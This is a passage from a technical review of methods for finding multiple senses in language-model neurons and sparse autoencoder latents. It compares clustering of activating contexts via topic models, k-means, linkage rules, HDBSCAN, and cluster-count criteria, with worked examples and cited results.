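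Whether this matters depends on the unit's inputs. If these are the outputs of neurons, the axes are meaningful, because a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately and rotating the neurons' outputs would change what the model computes. The residual stream has no such function. Apart from some details of normalization, rotating the whole stream and adjusting every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it gives a model with the same outputs. Foote's neurons in GPT-2 small and the latents of most SAEs discussed so far read from the residual stream.

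It is possible to work out what filtering does when the axes are completely arbitrary. Averaged over all rotations, the dot product of two filtered embeddings is

$$\frac{\|w\|^2\,(a\cdot b)+2\,(w\cdot a)(w\cdot b)}{d+2}.$$

The first term is the dot product multiplied by a constant. The second depends only on how strongly each context activates the unit. With thousands of coordinates, almost any rotation gives a result close to this average. So if the axes of the residual stream were no better than random ones, filtering would produce nearly the same clusters as raw activations. Any advantage over raw activations must therefore come from the particular axes that training produced.

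Evidence suggests that these axes are not random in practice, probably because of the training algorithm. Most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) tested the effect in a small matrix-fitting problem. Rotating the axes changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while the solution from ordinary gradient descent stayed the same up to rounding error. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that optimizers of this kind cause outlier activations in the hidden states of language models. It proposes OrthoAdam, which adapts step sizes along rotated axes instead and almost eliminates the outliers.

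These results weaken the objection by showing that training can treat some axes differently from others, but they don't answer it, because an axis with unusually large values need not correspond to anything meaningful. Foote's improvement could even come from suppressing the outlier dimensions, which filtering does if most neurons have small weights there. In that case, rescaling each coordinate of the raw activations might work just as well.

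It is safer to use coordinates that do have a meaning. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to units in image models, but its coordinates are the units of the preceding layer, so each entry is the contribution of one identifiable unit. It scales every vector to length one before clustering, so that the clusters reflect which units contributed and not how strongly. *PURE* (2024) takes a similar approach, using a partial backward pass through the network to estimate how much each lower-level neuron contributed. In one example, this separates images of hairy dogs from images of mazes, both of which activate the same neuron. Both methods assume that a unit with two meanings receives them through different parts of the network.

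Bağcı and colleagues then replace each unit with one subunit per cluster, whose activations add up to the original unit's activation. In the image model DINOv2, the coherence of the images that most activate a unit rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the subunits. Some of this increase is expected, because the score measures similarity using the model's own representations, and grouping images with similar inputs tends to raise it. A more convincing measure is how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation over the whole image set, including weak activations, which rose from 10.5 to 34.1. This is good evidence for the approach in image models, but it doesn't show how well the approach would work on text or on SAE latents.

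For a latent that reads the residual stream, there is an equivalent that doesn't depend on the axes. The residual stream is a sum of outputs $o_c$ from earlier parts of the model, such as attention heads, so

$$w\cdot x = \sum_c w\cdot o_c.$$

The investigator can represent a context by the list of values $w\cdot o_c$, which still sum to the pre-activation without the bias and do not change under rotation. Whether this representation separates senses well would need testing. Someone who prefers the original formula can apply a few random rotations to $w$ and $x$ and repeat the clustering. Any clusters that disappear depend on the original axes and need other evidence before anyone calls them senses. Those that remain do not depend on the axes, though they are likely to be clusters in the raw activations too.

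### Topic models

Topic models describe texts by the words they contain. The classic one is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), in which "latent" has its ordinary statistical meaning of "unobserved". Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, set out its assumptions about how a document comes into being:

1. The document gets a mixture of topics $\theta$, such as 70% tennis and 30% cooking, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of proportions that add up to one.
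2. For each word position, the process picks a topic at random according to $\theta$.
3. It then picks a word from that topic's word distribution $\beta_k$, which gives every word in the vocabulary a probability.

The probability that a given position contains the word $v$ is therefore

$$P(v)=\sum_k \theta_k\,\beta_{k,v}.$$

If "serve" has a probability of 0.04 in the tennis topic and 0.03 in the cooking topic, its probability in this document is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.03, or 0.037. Fitting the model means finding the topic mixtures and word distributions that best explain the observed words. The researcher has to choose the number of topics in advance.

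An investigator can apply LDA to one latent by treating each activating context as a document. LDA allows a context to belong to several topics at once, which is useful when a latent merges two concepts and some of its contexts contain both. LDA can represent those contexts as mixtures, whereas most clustering methods would assign each one to a single group. The topics' word distributions are also easy to read.

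LDA ignores word order, however, so it represents "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" identically. The usual preprocessing also removes punctuation and very common words, which makes LDA even less suitable for many latents. For the corrected-figures latent, it deletes "not" and "but", the words that matter most, and leaves vocabulary about football, medicines and public spending. LDA would then find three clear topics but miss what the contexts have in common.

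BERTopic, a newer method, groups texts by their embeddings. Jiang, Liu and Fisher (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic*, describe its standard procedure:

1. A sentence-embedding model turns each document into a vector. The default model produces 384 numbers per document.
2. An algorithm called UMAP compresses the vectors to fewer dimensions while trying to preserve which documents are close together.
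3. HDBSCAN, a method that looks for densely populated regions, groups the documents without needing the number of groups in advance.
4. BERTopic joins all the documents in a group into one long text and ranks words by how frequent they are in it and how rare they are in the other groups.

BERTopic ranks words after it forms the groups, so the ranking doesn't affect the grouping. Standard BERTopic therefore has the same weakness as PRISM, because both cluster sentence embeddings that don't depend on the latent. But each part of BERTopic can be replaced separately, so an investigator can use activations at the firing token instead of sentence embeddings and keep the rest. The ranked words then give a quick view of each group without relying on a language model's interpretation.

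#### Short contexts

Topic models work best on long documents, but activating contexts are often short. An excerpt of 32 tokens is only around 25 English words. In the "serve" example, if a context belongs entirely to one of the two topics and both are equally common, "serve" alone favors tennis by only 4 to 3. If the context also contains "racket", which has a probability of 0.01 in the tennis topic and 0.0001 in the cooking topic, the odds rise to 133 to 1. A short excerpt may not contain that second word.

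Jiang and colleagues tested both kinds of model on 14,238 short answers from childcare providers to a survey question about their biggest challenges. The answers averaged 15.6 words, and about a third had five or fewer. For the topic model, they used the structural topic model (STM), an extension of LDA that can use facts about each document, such as its date. They measured coherence by how often a topic's main words occur in the same answers, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means as often as chance would predict. STM scored about −0.08 and BERTopic 0.09. BERTopic's score rose to 0.12 when they attached the survey question to every answer before computing the embeddings. An embedding model with four times as many dimensions did slightly worse than the default, at 0.07.

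For a latent's contexts, the natural equivalent of the added question is more of the surrounding text. But more text also gives its subject more influence on the embedding, which causes false splits again. No window length avoids both problems for every latent, so it makes sense to try a short and a long window and see which groups appear in both.

The study also gives a reason to be cautious about the topics themselves, because it shows that a list of topic words can change a great deal while the texts stay practically the same. With 30 topics, correcting spelling mistakes in the answers left at least four of the top five words unchanged in 27 of BERTopic's topics, but no STM topic kept more than two. When Jiang and colleagues matched BERTopic's topics with STM's, no pair shared more than two of their top five words, although both models had found broad themes such as housing and debt. These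 comparisons come from a single random starting point, and survey answers differ from web text.

#### What the outlier group means

HDBSCAN marks documents outside any dense region as outliers, and BERTopic leaves them out of its topics. In the survey, BERTopic assigned 59% to 73% of the answers to topics, depending on the settings, so 27% to 41% were outliers.

A context can be an outlier among a latent's contexts for several reasons. It may be too short to resemble anything, it may combine two senses and fall between their groups, or it may belong to a rare sense with too few examples in the sample to form a dense region. An investigator who discards the outliers as noise therefore also discards any examples of the rare senses the search was meant to find.

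If the latent fires strongly on an outlier, the investigator should read it and look for similar contexts in a larger sample. A very large outlier group may mean that the representation is unsuitable or that the contexts form a continuous range with no dense regions.

### Treating each latent as one topic

Girrbach and Akata connect SAEs and topic models differently, by treating each latent as a topic. They describe an embedding as a sum of many small contributions, each in the direction of a topic. Under certain assumptions, the most probable explanation of an embedding is the one that minimizes the usual SAE training objective. They conclude that latents are better understood as themes that combine to explain a text than as mechanisms with a single meaning. The SAEs in their text experiments take embeddings of whole documents as input, rather than a language model's activations at single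 tokens.

Their method, SAE-TM, then learns which words go with each latent. Every latent $k$ gets one word distribution $B_k$, and the model predicts the words of a document as

$$P(v)=\pi P_0(v)+(1-\pi)\sum_k \theta_k B_{k,v},$$

where $\theta_k$ is the latent's share of the document's total activation. $P_0$ is the general frequency of each word, and with $\pi$ set to 0.3 it absorbs common words that belong to no particular theme. The method finally merges latents with similar word distributions into a smaller number of topics.

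This works well for describing a collection of documents. In one test, a language model saw five words from one topic and one from another, and had to pick out the one that didn't belong. With 50 topics, it succeeded 54% of the time on topics from SAE-TM and 45% on topics from the best competing method. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time.

But one distribution per latent can't show whether that latent has several senses. For the imagined latent that fires on Socrates and Los Angeles, $B_k$ would give high probabilities to "philosopher", "Athens", "freeway" and "Hollywood". A latent that fired only on texts about Greek philosophers in California could have the same distribution, because $B_k$ doesn't record whether the words occur in the same contexts. An odd mixture of top words may suggest several senses, but the intruder test can't determine whether the latent has them, because it was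 run on merged topics and not individual latents.

Testing whether a latent has several senses would require fitting several word distributions to that latent's contexts alone. No published study appears to do this. Girrbach and Akata mention 2025 work by Zheng and colleagues that uses SAE latents in place of words in a topic model, but this finds themes across a collection and does not separate the senses of a single latent.

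An investigator could easily take a window of text around each firing token, add a background distribution like $P_0$ to absorb common words, and fit LDA with two or three topics. If the latent has two senses with different vocabularies, most contexts should belong almost entirely to one topic or the other. But the corrected-figures latent would show the same pattern, with one topic for each subject. The investigator would therefore also need to write new sentences that keep a topic's vocabulary but leave out the suspected trigger, and check whether the latent still fires.

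## Clustering methods and linkage rules

Once each context is a vector, a clustering algorithm groups the vectors. PRISM uses k-means, Foote uses hierarchical agglomerative clustering, and BERTopic uses the density-based method HDBSCAN. These algorithms can group the same contexts differently. The result of hierarchical clustering also depends on the linkage rule, which defines the distance between two groups.

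### k-means

The investigator chooses the number of clusters, $k$, in advance. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It picks $k$ starting centres, usually at random.
2. It assigns each context to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the mean of its contexts.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no context changes cluster.

These steps reduce the total squared distance between the contexts and their centres,

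$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in C_j}\|x-\mu_j\|^2,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $C_j$. Different starting points can lead to different results, so it is common to run k-means several times and keep the result with the lowest total.

The method works best when the groups are round and similar in width and size. It puts every context in a cluster, however badly it fits, and it returns $k$ clusters even if the latent has only one sense. PRISM always uses five clusters. Kopf and colleagues argue that a fixed number balances detail against readability, and they rely on comparing the labels later to detect when the five clusters are alike.

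K-means can miss a rare sense even when it is far from everything else, because a small group adds little to the total squared distance that k-means minimizes. Suppose a latent's main sense occurs in two topics, with 490 contexts at position 0 on a line and 490 at position 1, and a rare sense has 20 contexts at position 4. With $k=2$, giving the rare sense its own cluster leaves a total of 245. Splitting the main sense by topic and adding the rare sense to the nearer half lowers the total to 173, so the clustering with the lowest total fails to separate the two senses. The rare sense would need at least 29 contexts to get its own cluster. With $k=3$, the rare sense gets its own cluster in this example, but a main sense that occurs in many topics can use up the extra clusters too.

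*SARL* (2026) groups the steps in a language model's reasoning. It uses k-means for mathematics problems, where the steps follow a regular pattern, and HDBSCAN for open-ended tasks, where they vary more. The contexts that activate an unexamined latent are probably more like the steps in open-ended tasks.

### Hierarchical clustering

Agglomerative clustering starts with each context in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. A tree diagram called a dendrogram records the merges. Each context is a leaf, and the height at which two branches join is the distance between the two clusters when they merged. To get a set of clusters, the investigator cuts the tree at a chosen height and keeps only the merges below it.

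For clusters $A$ and $B$ with $n_A$ and $n_B$ contexts and means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the four common linkage rules are:

$$d_{\text{single}}(A,B)=\min_{a\in A,\;b\in B} d(a,b)$$

$$d_{\text{complete}}(A,B)=\max_{a\in A,\;b\in B} d(a,b)$$

$$d_{\text{average}}(A,B)=\frac{1}{n_A n_B}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B} d(a,b)$$

$$d_{\text{Ward}}(A,B)=\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A+n_B}\,\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2$$

Single linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their closest pair of contexts, complete linkage by their most distant pair, and average linkage by the mean distance over all pairs with one context from each cluster. Ward linkage uses the amount by which merging the two clusters would increase the total squared distance from contexts to their cluster means, which is the total that k-means minimizes.

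It takes little extra work to try several rules. After merging $A$ and $B$, a program can find the distance from the new cluster to any other cluster $C$ with the Lance–Williams formula,

$$d(A\cup B,\,C)=\alpha_A\,d(A,C)+\alpha_B\,d(B,C)+\beta\,d(A,B)+\gamma\,\lvert d(A,C)-d(B,C)\rvert.$$

With $\alpha_A=\alpha_B=\tfrac12$ and $\beta=0$, setting $\gamma=-\tfrac12$ gives the smaller of the two old distances, which is single linkage, and $\gamma=+\tfrac12$ gives the larger, which is complete linkage. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives weighted average linkage, which weights the two merged clusters equally regardless of their sizes. According to *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026), about 20 algorithms now fit this formula or an extension of it.

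#### A worked example

Suppose a latent has four contexts, at positions 0, 0.29, 0.61 and 0.9 on a line. Every linkage rule first merges the two on the left and the two on the right, since the contexts in each pair are 0.29 apart. The distances between a context on the left and one on the right are 0.32, 0.61, 0.61 and 0.9. Single linkage uses the smallest of these as the distance between the two pairs, average linkage uses their mean, and complete linkage uses the largest.

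| Linkage | Height of the last merge | Clusters when cut at 0.5 | Clusters when cut at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.61 | 2 | 1 |
| Complete | 0.90 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who counts each cluster as a sense would call this latent monosemantic with single linkage and polysemantic with complete linkage, even though the contexts are the same. With average linkage, the answer depends on where the dendrogram is cut.

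With Ward linkage, the number of clusters can even depend on the software. The formula above gives 0.37 for the last merge, which means one cluster at either cut. *Hierarchical clustering with OWA-based linkages, the Lance-Williams formula, and dendrogram inversions* (2023) defines Ward linkage as twice that amount, or 0.74, and some programs report the square root of the doubled value, or 0.86. Both of these values mean two clusters at either cut. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, found that widely used software packages express the criterion differently, so a published cut height is hard to reuse without knowing which software produced it.

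If the investigator had asked for two clusters instead of choosing a height, all four rules would have returned the same two pairs. Fixing the number of clusters doesn't always make the rules agree, however. *Classifying the typefaces of the Gutenberg 42-line bible* (2010) grouped printed specimens of the letter i into three clusters, and two specimens swapped clusters between single and complete linkage.

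### Chains and compact groups

Single linkage merges two clusters as soon as one context in the first is close to one in the second. A series of small steps can therefore connect contexts that have little in common, which is known as chaining. Chaining is useful for a latent that fires on any mention of a person's age, because contexts about newborns and centenarians end up in one cluster through the ages in between. For a latent with two senses, however, one ambiguous context can merge the clusters for both senses.

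The merged latents from the first section are especially likely to have their distinct meanings joined into one cluster. If such a latent fires on either of two concepts, we can represent contexts with only the first concept as (1, 0), those with only the second as (0, 1), and those with both as (1, 1). The cosine distance between the two single-concept groups is 1, but each is only 0.29 from the mixed contexts, so single linkage joins everything at 0.29. Average linkage first merges the mixed contexts with one of the single-concept groups. If the two are equally numerous, the merged cluster is 0.65 from the other group, and a cut at 0.5 leaves two clusters. But if the mixed contexts outnumber the group they join by more than about 2.4 to 1, that distance falls below 0.5 and the same cut leaves only one cluster. Mixed contexts are likely to be this numerous in a sample of only the strongest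 activations, because those contexts contain both concepts.

Complete linkage keeps the two concepts apart in all these cases, because no cluster can contain two contexts further apart than the cut height. Huang and Wu (2026) chose it in *Examining the Limits of Word2Vec with Toki Pona* because they wanted compact groups and feared that loosely related words would form long, incoherent ones. They were grouping the words of a constructed language that has about 130 words, many with several meanings. But complete linkage has to divide any sense wider than the cut, so it would produce a false split for the age latent. A single unusual context can also prevent a merge, which is why *Linear time Evidence Accumulation Clustering with KMeans* (2023) calls the rule very restrictive and prefers average linkage as the most reasonable of the three.

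The number of clusters found at a fixed cut height also depends on sample size. As an investigator collects more contexts of one sense, the gaps between neighbours shrink, while the distance between the two most different contexts grows. Single linkage therefore tends to find fewer clusters in a larger sample and complete linkage more, even though the latent hasn't changed. Average linkage is less sensitive to sample size because a mean over many pairs varies less as the sample grows.

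The rules also treat rare senses differently. Ward linkage multiplies the squared distance between two means by $n_A n_B/(n_A+n_B)$, which is 250 for two groups of 500 contexts but only 19.6 for groups of 980 and 20. At the same distance, the result for the unequal groups is about a thirteenth as large, so Ward linkage merges a rare sense into the main one more readily than it merges two equal halves. Average linkage has no such factor, so a distant group of 20 keeps its own cluster, but so does a single stray context. The investigator then has to read the smallest clusters to find out which of them are senses.

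### Ward linkage and cosine distance

Single, complete and average linkage work with any measure of distance, but Ward linkage doesn't, because, as *Data Aggregation for Hierarchical Clustering* (2023) explains, it is closely tied to variance and to Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Researchers usually compare text embeddings by cosine distance, which can break the rules of Euclidean geometry. In the example of the merged latent, the distance from the first concept to the second is 1, but the distances through the mixed contexts add up to only 0.59. In Euclidean space, a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so no arrangement of points has these distances, and there are no cluster means for Ward's formula to compare. Some programs don't allow Ward linkage with cosine distance, but others accept a table of cosine distances and return clusters without a warning.

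The usual solution is to scale every vector to length one first. For such vectors,

$$\|a-b\|^2=2\,(1-\cos(a,b)),$$

so the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. Ward linkage can then work from the scaled vectors themselves. The same step makes k-means group contexts by direction and not by length, since its centres are means too. Cut heights don't carry over, however: a cosine distance of 0.5 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 1.

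Average linkage with cosine distance avoids the problem. This combination is common in word sense induction, which groups the occurrences of a word by meaning without a list of its meanings. *Combining Neural Language Models for WordSense Induction* (2020) uses it, as does *Word Sense Induction with Hierarchical Clustering and Mutual Information Maximization* (2022), which takes its setup from earlier work.

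### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN looks for dense regions in five main steps:

1. For each context, it finds the distance to the $m$-th nearest neighbour, called the core distance. This is small in crowded regions.
2. It replaces the distance between two contexts $a$ and $b$ with the largest of three numbers: $d(a,b)$, the core distance of $a$ and the core distance of $b$.
3. It connects all the contexts with a network of links whose total length is as small as possible.
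4. It removes the links one at a time, starting with the longest. If a group falls into two parts that both reach a minimum size, they become separate clusters. Smaller parts drop out as noise.
5. It keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities.

*Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026) points out that with $m=0$ the second step changes nothing and the hierarchy is the same as in single linkage. HDBSCAN is therefore a form of single linkage with some protection against chaining, because a lone context between two senses has a large core distance and no longer provides a short link between them. Like single linkage, it can also find long or curved groups that k-means would split.

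In the worked example with $m=2$, the two middle contexts have core distances of 0.32 and the outer ones 0.61. The outer contexts therefore drop out first, and the two pairs produced by every linkage rule never appear. Four contexts are far too few for a density method, but the same problem can occur in a larger sample when two senses overlap and the region they share is denser than either end.

Whether a rare sense gets its own cluster depends mostly on the minimum cluster size. *Scene Graph-Guided Generative AI Framework for Synthesizing and Evaluating Industrial Hazard Scenarios* (2025) set it to 30 when grouping accounts of workplace accidents, to suppress tiny clusters. With that setting, HDBSCAN could not form a separate cluster for a sense with only 20 excerpts in PRISM's sample.

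Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN can return a single cluster or none. That is one reason *Clustering without clusters* (2026), a study of brain activity recordings, compares the two. The study runs HDBSCAN with minimum cluster sizes from 0.25% to 12% of the data and records the number of clusters and the share of noise for each, to distinguish several real clusters from one continuous cloud with a dense core. The same procedure could help with latents that may respond to a continuous range of contexts. For 1,000 contexts, the minimum sizes would run from about 3 to 120. The widely used Python package for HDBSCAN doesn't return a single cluster unless the user turns that option on, so by default a latent with one sense can only come out as several clusters or as all noise.

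### What interpretability studies chose

Foote applied hierarchical clustering to the cosine distances between weight-filtered embeddings and cut the tree at 0.5. Foote chose a hierarchical method because a neuron may have related and unrelated behaviours, and a dendrogram shows both. Very similar examples with the same key token merge first, near the bottom of the tree. Higher up, related clusters lie close together, such as two that concern numbers of events.

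Foote doesn't name the linkage rule, which is a serious omission because the choice of rule alone can determine whether a cut at this height produces one cluster or two. However, Foote describes the height of each branch point in the dendrogram as the average distance between the two clusters, which suggests average linkage. If so, any two clusters that remain after the cut must have an average distance above 0.5, so part of the separation Foote reports between clusters would come from the cut itself.

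Two clustering methods can also be combined. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) clustered the 100 images that most activated each neuron they studied in the image classifier Inception V3. They used Ward linkage on Euclidean distances, with a cut at 15, to find the number of clusters. They then ran k-means with that number, because the cluster centres made it easy to discard images that fitted their cluster poorly.

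For one neuron, the first step found separate clusters for apples, sports scenes and three images dominated by a net-like pattern. The method then dropped the net cluster because it had fewer than five images, and in the end only 52 of the 100 images remained. With a cut between about 16 and 28, the nets would not have formed their own cluster. Like BERTopic's outliers, such a small group is worth following up in a larger sample before anyone discards it.

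### Evidence from word senses

No published study appears to have compared linkage rules for clustering the contexts of a single latent. The closest measurements come from word sense induction, where the contexts being clustered all share the same word, whereas the contexts that activate most latents do not.

*Compositional Distributional Semantics with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras* (2015) compared Ward and complete linkage on nouns from a 2010 competition. The comparison used V-measure, which rewards clusters that contain only one sense and senses that stay in one cluster. The last column appears to be the average number of clusters per word.

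| Linkage and distance | V-measure | Clusters per word |
|---|---|---|
| Ward, correlation | 0.14 | 3.14 |
| Complete, correlation | 0.11 | 2.66 |
| Ward, cosine | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| Complete, cosine | 0.06 | 1.74 |
| Ward, Euclidean | 0.05 | 1.44 |
| Complete, Euclidean | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Ward linkage scores highest with every distance, but the ranking by score exactly matches the ranking by number of clusters, and V-measure tends to reward splitting. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026) found that, on data from the same competition, putting every occurrence in its own cluster scores 0.32, while using one cluster per word scores 0. Ward linkage may therefore score highest only because it split the words more. The table also suggests that the choice of distance matters more than the choice of linkage.

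Ward linkage did much worse than weighted average linkage in *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007). For adjectives, Ward linkage was right 54% to 58% of the time, depending on the features used to describe the contexts, and weighted average linkage was right 68% to 73% of the time. Ward linkage tends to form groups of equal size, which should do the most harm when one sense dominates, and the most common sense accounted for 83% of these occurrences on average. Labeling every occurrence with the most common sense would have beaten both methods. For the noun "bill", where the most common sense had a share of only 68%, the gap was two percentage points with one set of features but 15 with another.

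In *How much does a word weigh?*, Arefyev, Ermolaev and Panchenko (2018) got good results on all three of their Russian datasets of ambiguous words using Ward linkage with two or three clusters. Average linkage did slightly better on one dataset but needed ten clusters, perhaps because several of them held stray contexts. They also tried HDBSCAN but dropped it after preliminary tests because other methods looked more promising. Together, these results favor Ward linkage when the senses are of similar size and some form of average linkage when one sense dominates. Average linkage is therefore the better default for finding a latent's rare second sense, with complete linkage as a check.

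Many of these datasets contain mostly words that are known to be ambiguous. Mosolova and colleagues instead drew verbs, nouns and adjectives from a general English corpus, including words with only one sense, and scored each occurrence by how well its cluster matched its true sense. Putting all occurrences of a word in one cluster scored 73.6, and no method without access to a dictionary did better. Hierarchical clustering scored higher than X-means, a version of k-means that chooses its own number of clusters, on verbs but lower on nouns. Mosolova and colleagues suggest that this is because X-means tends to make fewer clusters, which suits words with fewer senses. An algorithm can therefore look accurate just because it tends to make about the right number of clusters for the data, and nobody knows what number is right for latents.

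The study also found an easy way to improve hierarchical clustering. Adding up to 150 extra sentences per word before clustering raised its score from 71.1 to 73.6, level with the one-cluster rule. For a latent, this means clustering more contexts than anyone intends to read. Asking a language model to sort the occurrences directly worked less well. GPT-4o scored 66.9, and two Llama models tended to stray from the task after about 300 examples. Newer models may do better.

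## Choosing the number of clusters

K-means divides a latent's contexts into as many clusters as the investigator asks for, whether or not the latent has that many senses. Suppose a latent has one sense and its contexts follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, along a line, with a variance of 1. If $k$ is 2, the algorithm cuts the curve at its mean. The centre of each half then lies $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, from the mean, and the variance left within the clusters is

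$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\approx 0.36.$$

The cut removes 64% of the variance, although there is only one group. Three clusters remove 81% and five remove 92%.

The traditional way to choose $k$ is to plot the remaining variance against $k$ and look for an elbow, the point where the curve flattens. For a single normal group in one dimension, the remaining variance is 1, 0.36, 0.19, 0.12 and 0.08 for one to five clusters, so the sharpest bend is at two even though there is only one group. Requiring each added cluster to reduce the variance by some minimum fraction doesn't solve this problem, because the reduction depends on the number of dimensions. Cutting the group in two removes 64% of the variance in one dimension, but only 0.64% if the group is equally wide in 100 dimensions.

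### PRISM's results with one to ten clusters

Kopf and colleagues tested PRISM with one, three and ten clusters, as well as its usual five, on 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored every label by AUC, where 0.5 is chance, and recorded the best and mean scores for each neuron. The table shows these scores averaged over neurons, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column shows the score expected for the best label by chance.

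| Clusters | AUC of the best label | Mean AUC of all labels | Best label by luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 (0.66–0.83) | 0.75 (0.66–0.83) | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.82 (0.74–0.89) | 0.69 (0.64–0.74) | about 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.85 (0.78–0.91) | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 (0.83–0.93) | 0.61 (0.58–0.64) | about 0.69 |

Kopf and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off in which more clusters isolate more specific patterns, which improves the best label, but also break up coherent patterns, which lowers the mean.

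The first half of that reading is doubtful, because the best score rises with the number of labels tried, even if the labels are worthless. As a control, Kopf and colleagues gave each neuron five labels written for other neurons. These labels had a mean AUC of 0.52, but the best of the five scored 0.65, so picking the best added 0.13. The values for three and ten clusters in the last column are estimates extrapolated from this result, assuming that random labels' scores are independent and normally distributed.

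Going from one cluster to ten should raise the best score by about 0.17 through luck, but the real labels' best score rose by only 0.13. The comparison is rough, since scores that are already high have less room to rise, but it means the increase is not evidence that extra clusters find extra patterns. The labels do carry information, because they beat the random labels at every $k$, but it is unproven that clustering adds to that information. A direct test would divide the same highly activating excerpts into $k$ random groups, label those groups, and compare their best label with the best label from the real clusters.

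The mean score is not inflated in this way, so its fall deserves more attention. It drops from about 0.75 to 0.61, so the added labels are usually worse than the first, not just rewordings of it. One likely reason is that they are based on excerpts that activate the latent less strongly. At 20 excerpts per label, PRISM uses the top 20 of 1,000 with one cluster and up to 200 with ten. The clustering could also be splitting a single meaning. If it divides the excerpts for the corrected-figures latent ("not 40 but 45") by subject, one label might be "football results". Most texts written to fit that label will contain no corrections, so the latent won't fire on them.

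This also weakens the case for a fixed $k$. Kopf and colleagues rely on similar labels to reveal when a latent has only one sense. This works for some latents, such as one in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, whose five labels all refer to time. But a comparison of wording would count "football results", "drug doses" and "council spending" as three meanings. A fixed $k$ can also be too small, so that two senses share a cluster and a label. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number can't guarantee that the labels cover all of a unit's concepts, or even the most important ones, and they leave a fuller study of the number of clusters to future work.

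### The silhouette

Several methods choose $k$ from the data. For this purpose, the most important difference between them is whether they can return a single cluster. The gap statistic and comparison with a null sample can, a stability test can only with an added threshold, and the silhouette can't.

The silhouette measures how much closer a context is to its own cluster than to the next one. For context $i$, let $a(i)$ be its mean distance to the other contexts in its cluster. Let $b(i)$ be its mean distance to the contexts of another cluster, taking whichever cluster makes this smallest. Then

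$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}.$$

The value $s(i)$ is near 1 for a context deep inside a well-separated cluster, near 0 for one on a boundary, and negative for one closer to another cluster than to its own. The investigator averages $s(i)$ over all contexts for each $k$ and keeps the $k$ with the highest average. With one cluster there is no other cluster, so $b(i)$ is undefined and the search has to start at $k = 2$.

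A latent with one sense can still have a silhouette score high enough to suggest two. Cutting a normal distribution at its mean gives an average silhouette of about 0.55, and by a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.5 is "reasonable" structure.

Because the average silhouette weights every context equally, rare senses also have little effect on it. The previous section described a latent with 490 contexts of its main sense at position 0, 490 at position 1, and 20 contexts of a rare sense at position 4. With two clusters, separating the rare sense gives an average silhouette of 0.86, while splitting the main sense and adding the rare one to the nearer half gives 0.93. The silhouette is therefore higher for the same wrong split that k-means produces. It is highest at three clusters, which isolate the rare sense but also split the main sense by topic.

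### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed comparing the clusters with those that the same algorithm finds in data without any groups. The comparison uses the total spread within clusters,

$$W_k=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{\text{pairs }\{a,b\}\subset C_j} d(a,b),$$

where cluster $C_j$ contains $n_j$ contexts and the inner sum adds up the distances between them, counting each pair once. If $d$ is the squared Euclidean distance, $W_k$ is the total that k-means minimizes. The gap statistic is

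$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)=E^*[\log W_k]-\log W_k,$$

where $E^*$ is the average over artificial datasets of the same size. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cluster the real contexts with $k=1, 2, 3$ and so on, and record $\log W_k$ each time.
2. Generate a number of artificial datasets from a reference distribution with no groups, and cluster each of them in the same way.
3. Subtract the real $\log W_k$ from the artificial average to get $\mathrm{Gap}(k)$, and work out its standard error $s_k$ from the variation between the artificial datasets.
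4. Choose the smallest $k$ for which $\mathrm{Gap}(k)\ge \mathrm{Gap}(k+1)-s_{k+1}$.

*Exclusive Row Biclustering for Gene Expression Using a Combinatorial Auction Approach* (2018) points out that the reference data contain a single cluster. The comparison starts at $k=1$, and the procedure stops there if adding a second cluster improves the fit to the real data no more than it improves the fit to the reference data.

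*Uncovering the formation of ultra-compact dwarf galaxies by multivariate statistical analysis* (2012) describes the two usual reference distributions. The first is uniform over the observed range of each coordinate, and the second is uniform over a box aligned with the directions in which the data vary most. The second suits text embeddings better in principle, because their coordinates are often correlated, but *A Data-Driven Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters in Hierarchical Clustering* (2016) reports that the simpler first one does better in many cases.

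For normally distributed data on a line, the gap statistic correctly returns one cluster. Splitting the data in half removes 64% of its variance, while splitting the uniform reference data in half removes 75%, so adding a second cluster improves the fit less for the real data than for the reference data.

A latent can have a rare second sense even if its contexts count as one cluster by the same benchmark. Suppose a latent has two senses, and the contexts of each follow a normal distribution on a line with a standard deviation of 1. If the senses are equally common, splitting the contexts between them removes more than 75% of the variance once their centres are about 3 apart. If one sense makes up only 2% of the contexts, the centres have to be more than 12 apart. The required distance is smaller in more dimensions, but small groups remain much harder to detect than large ones.

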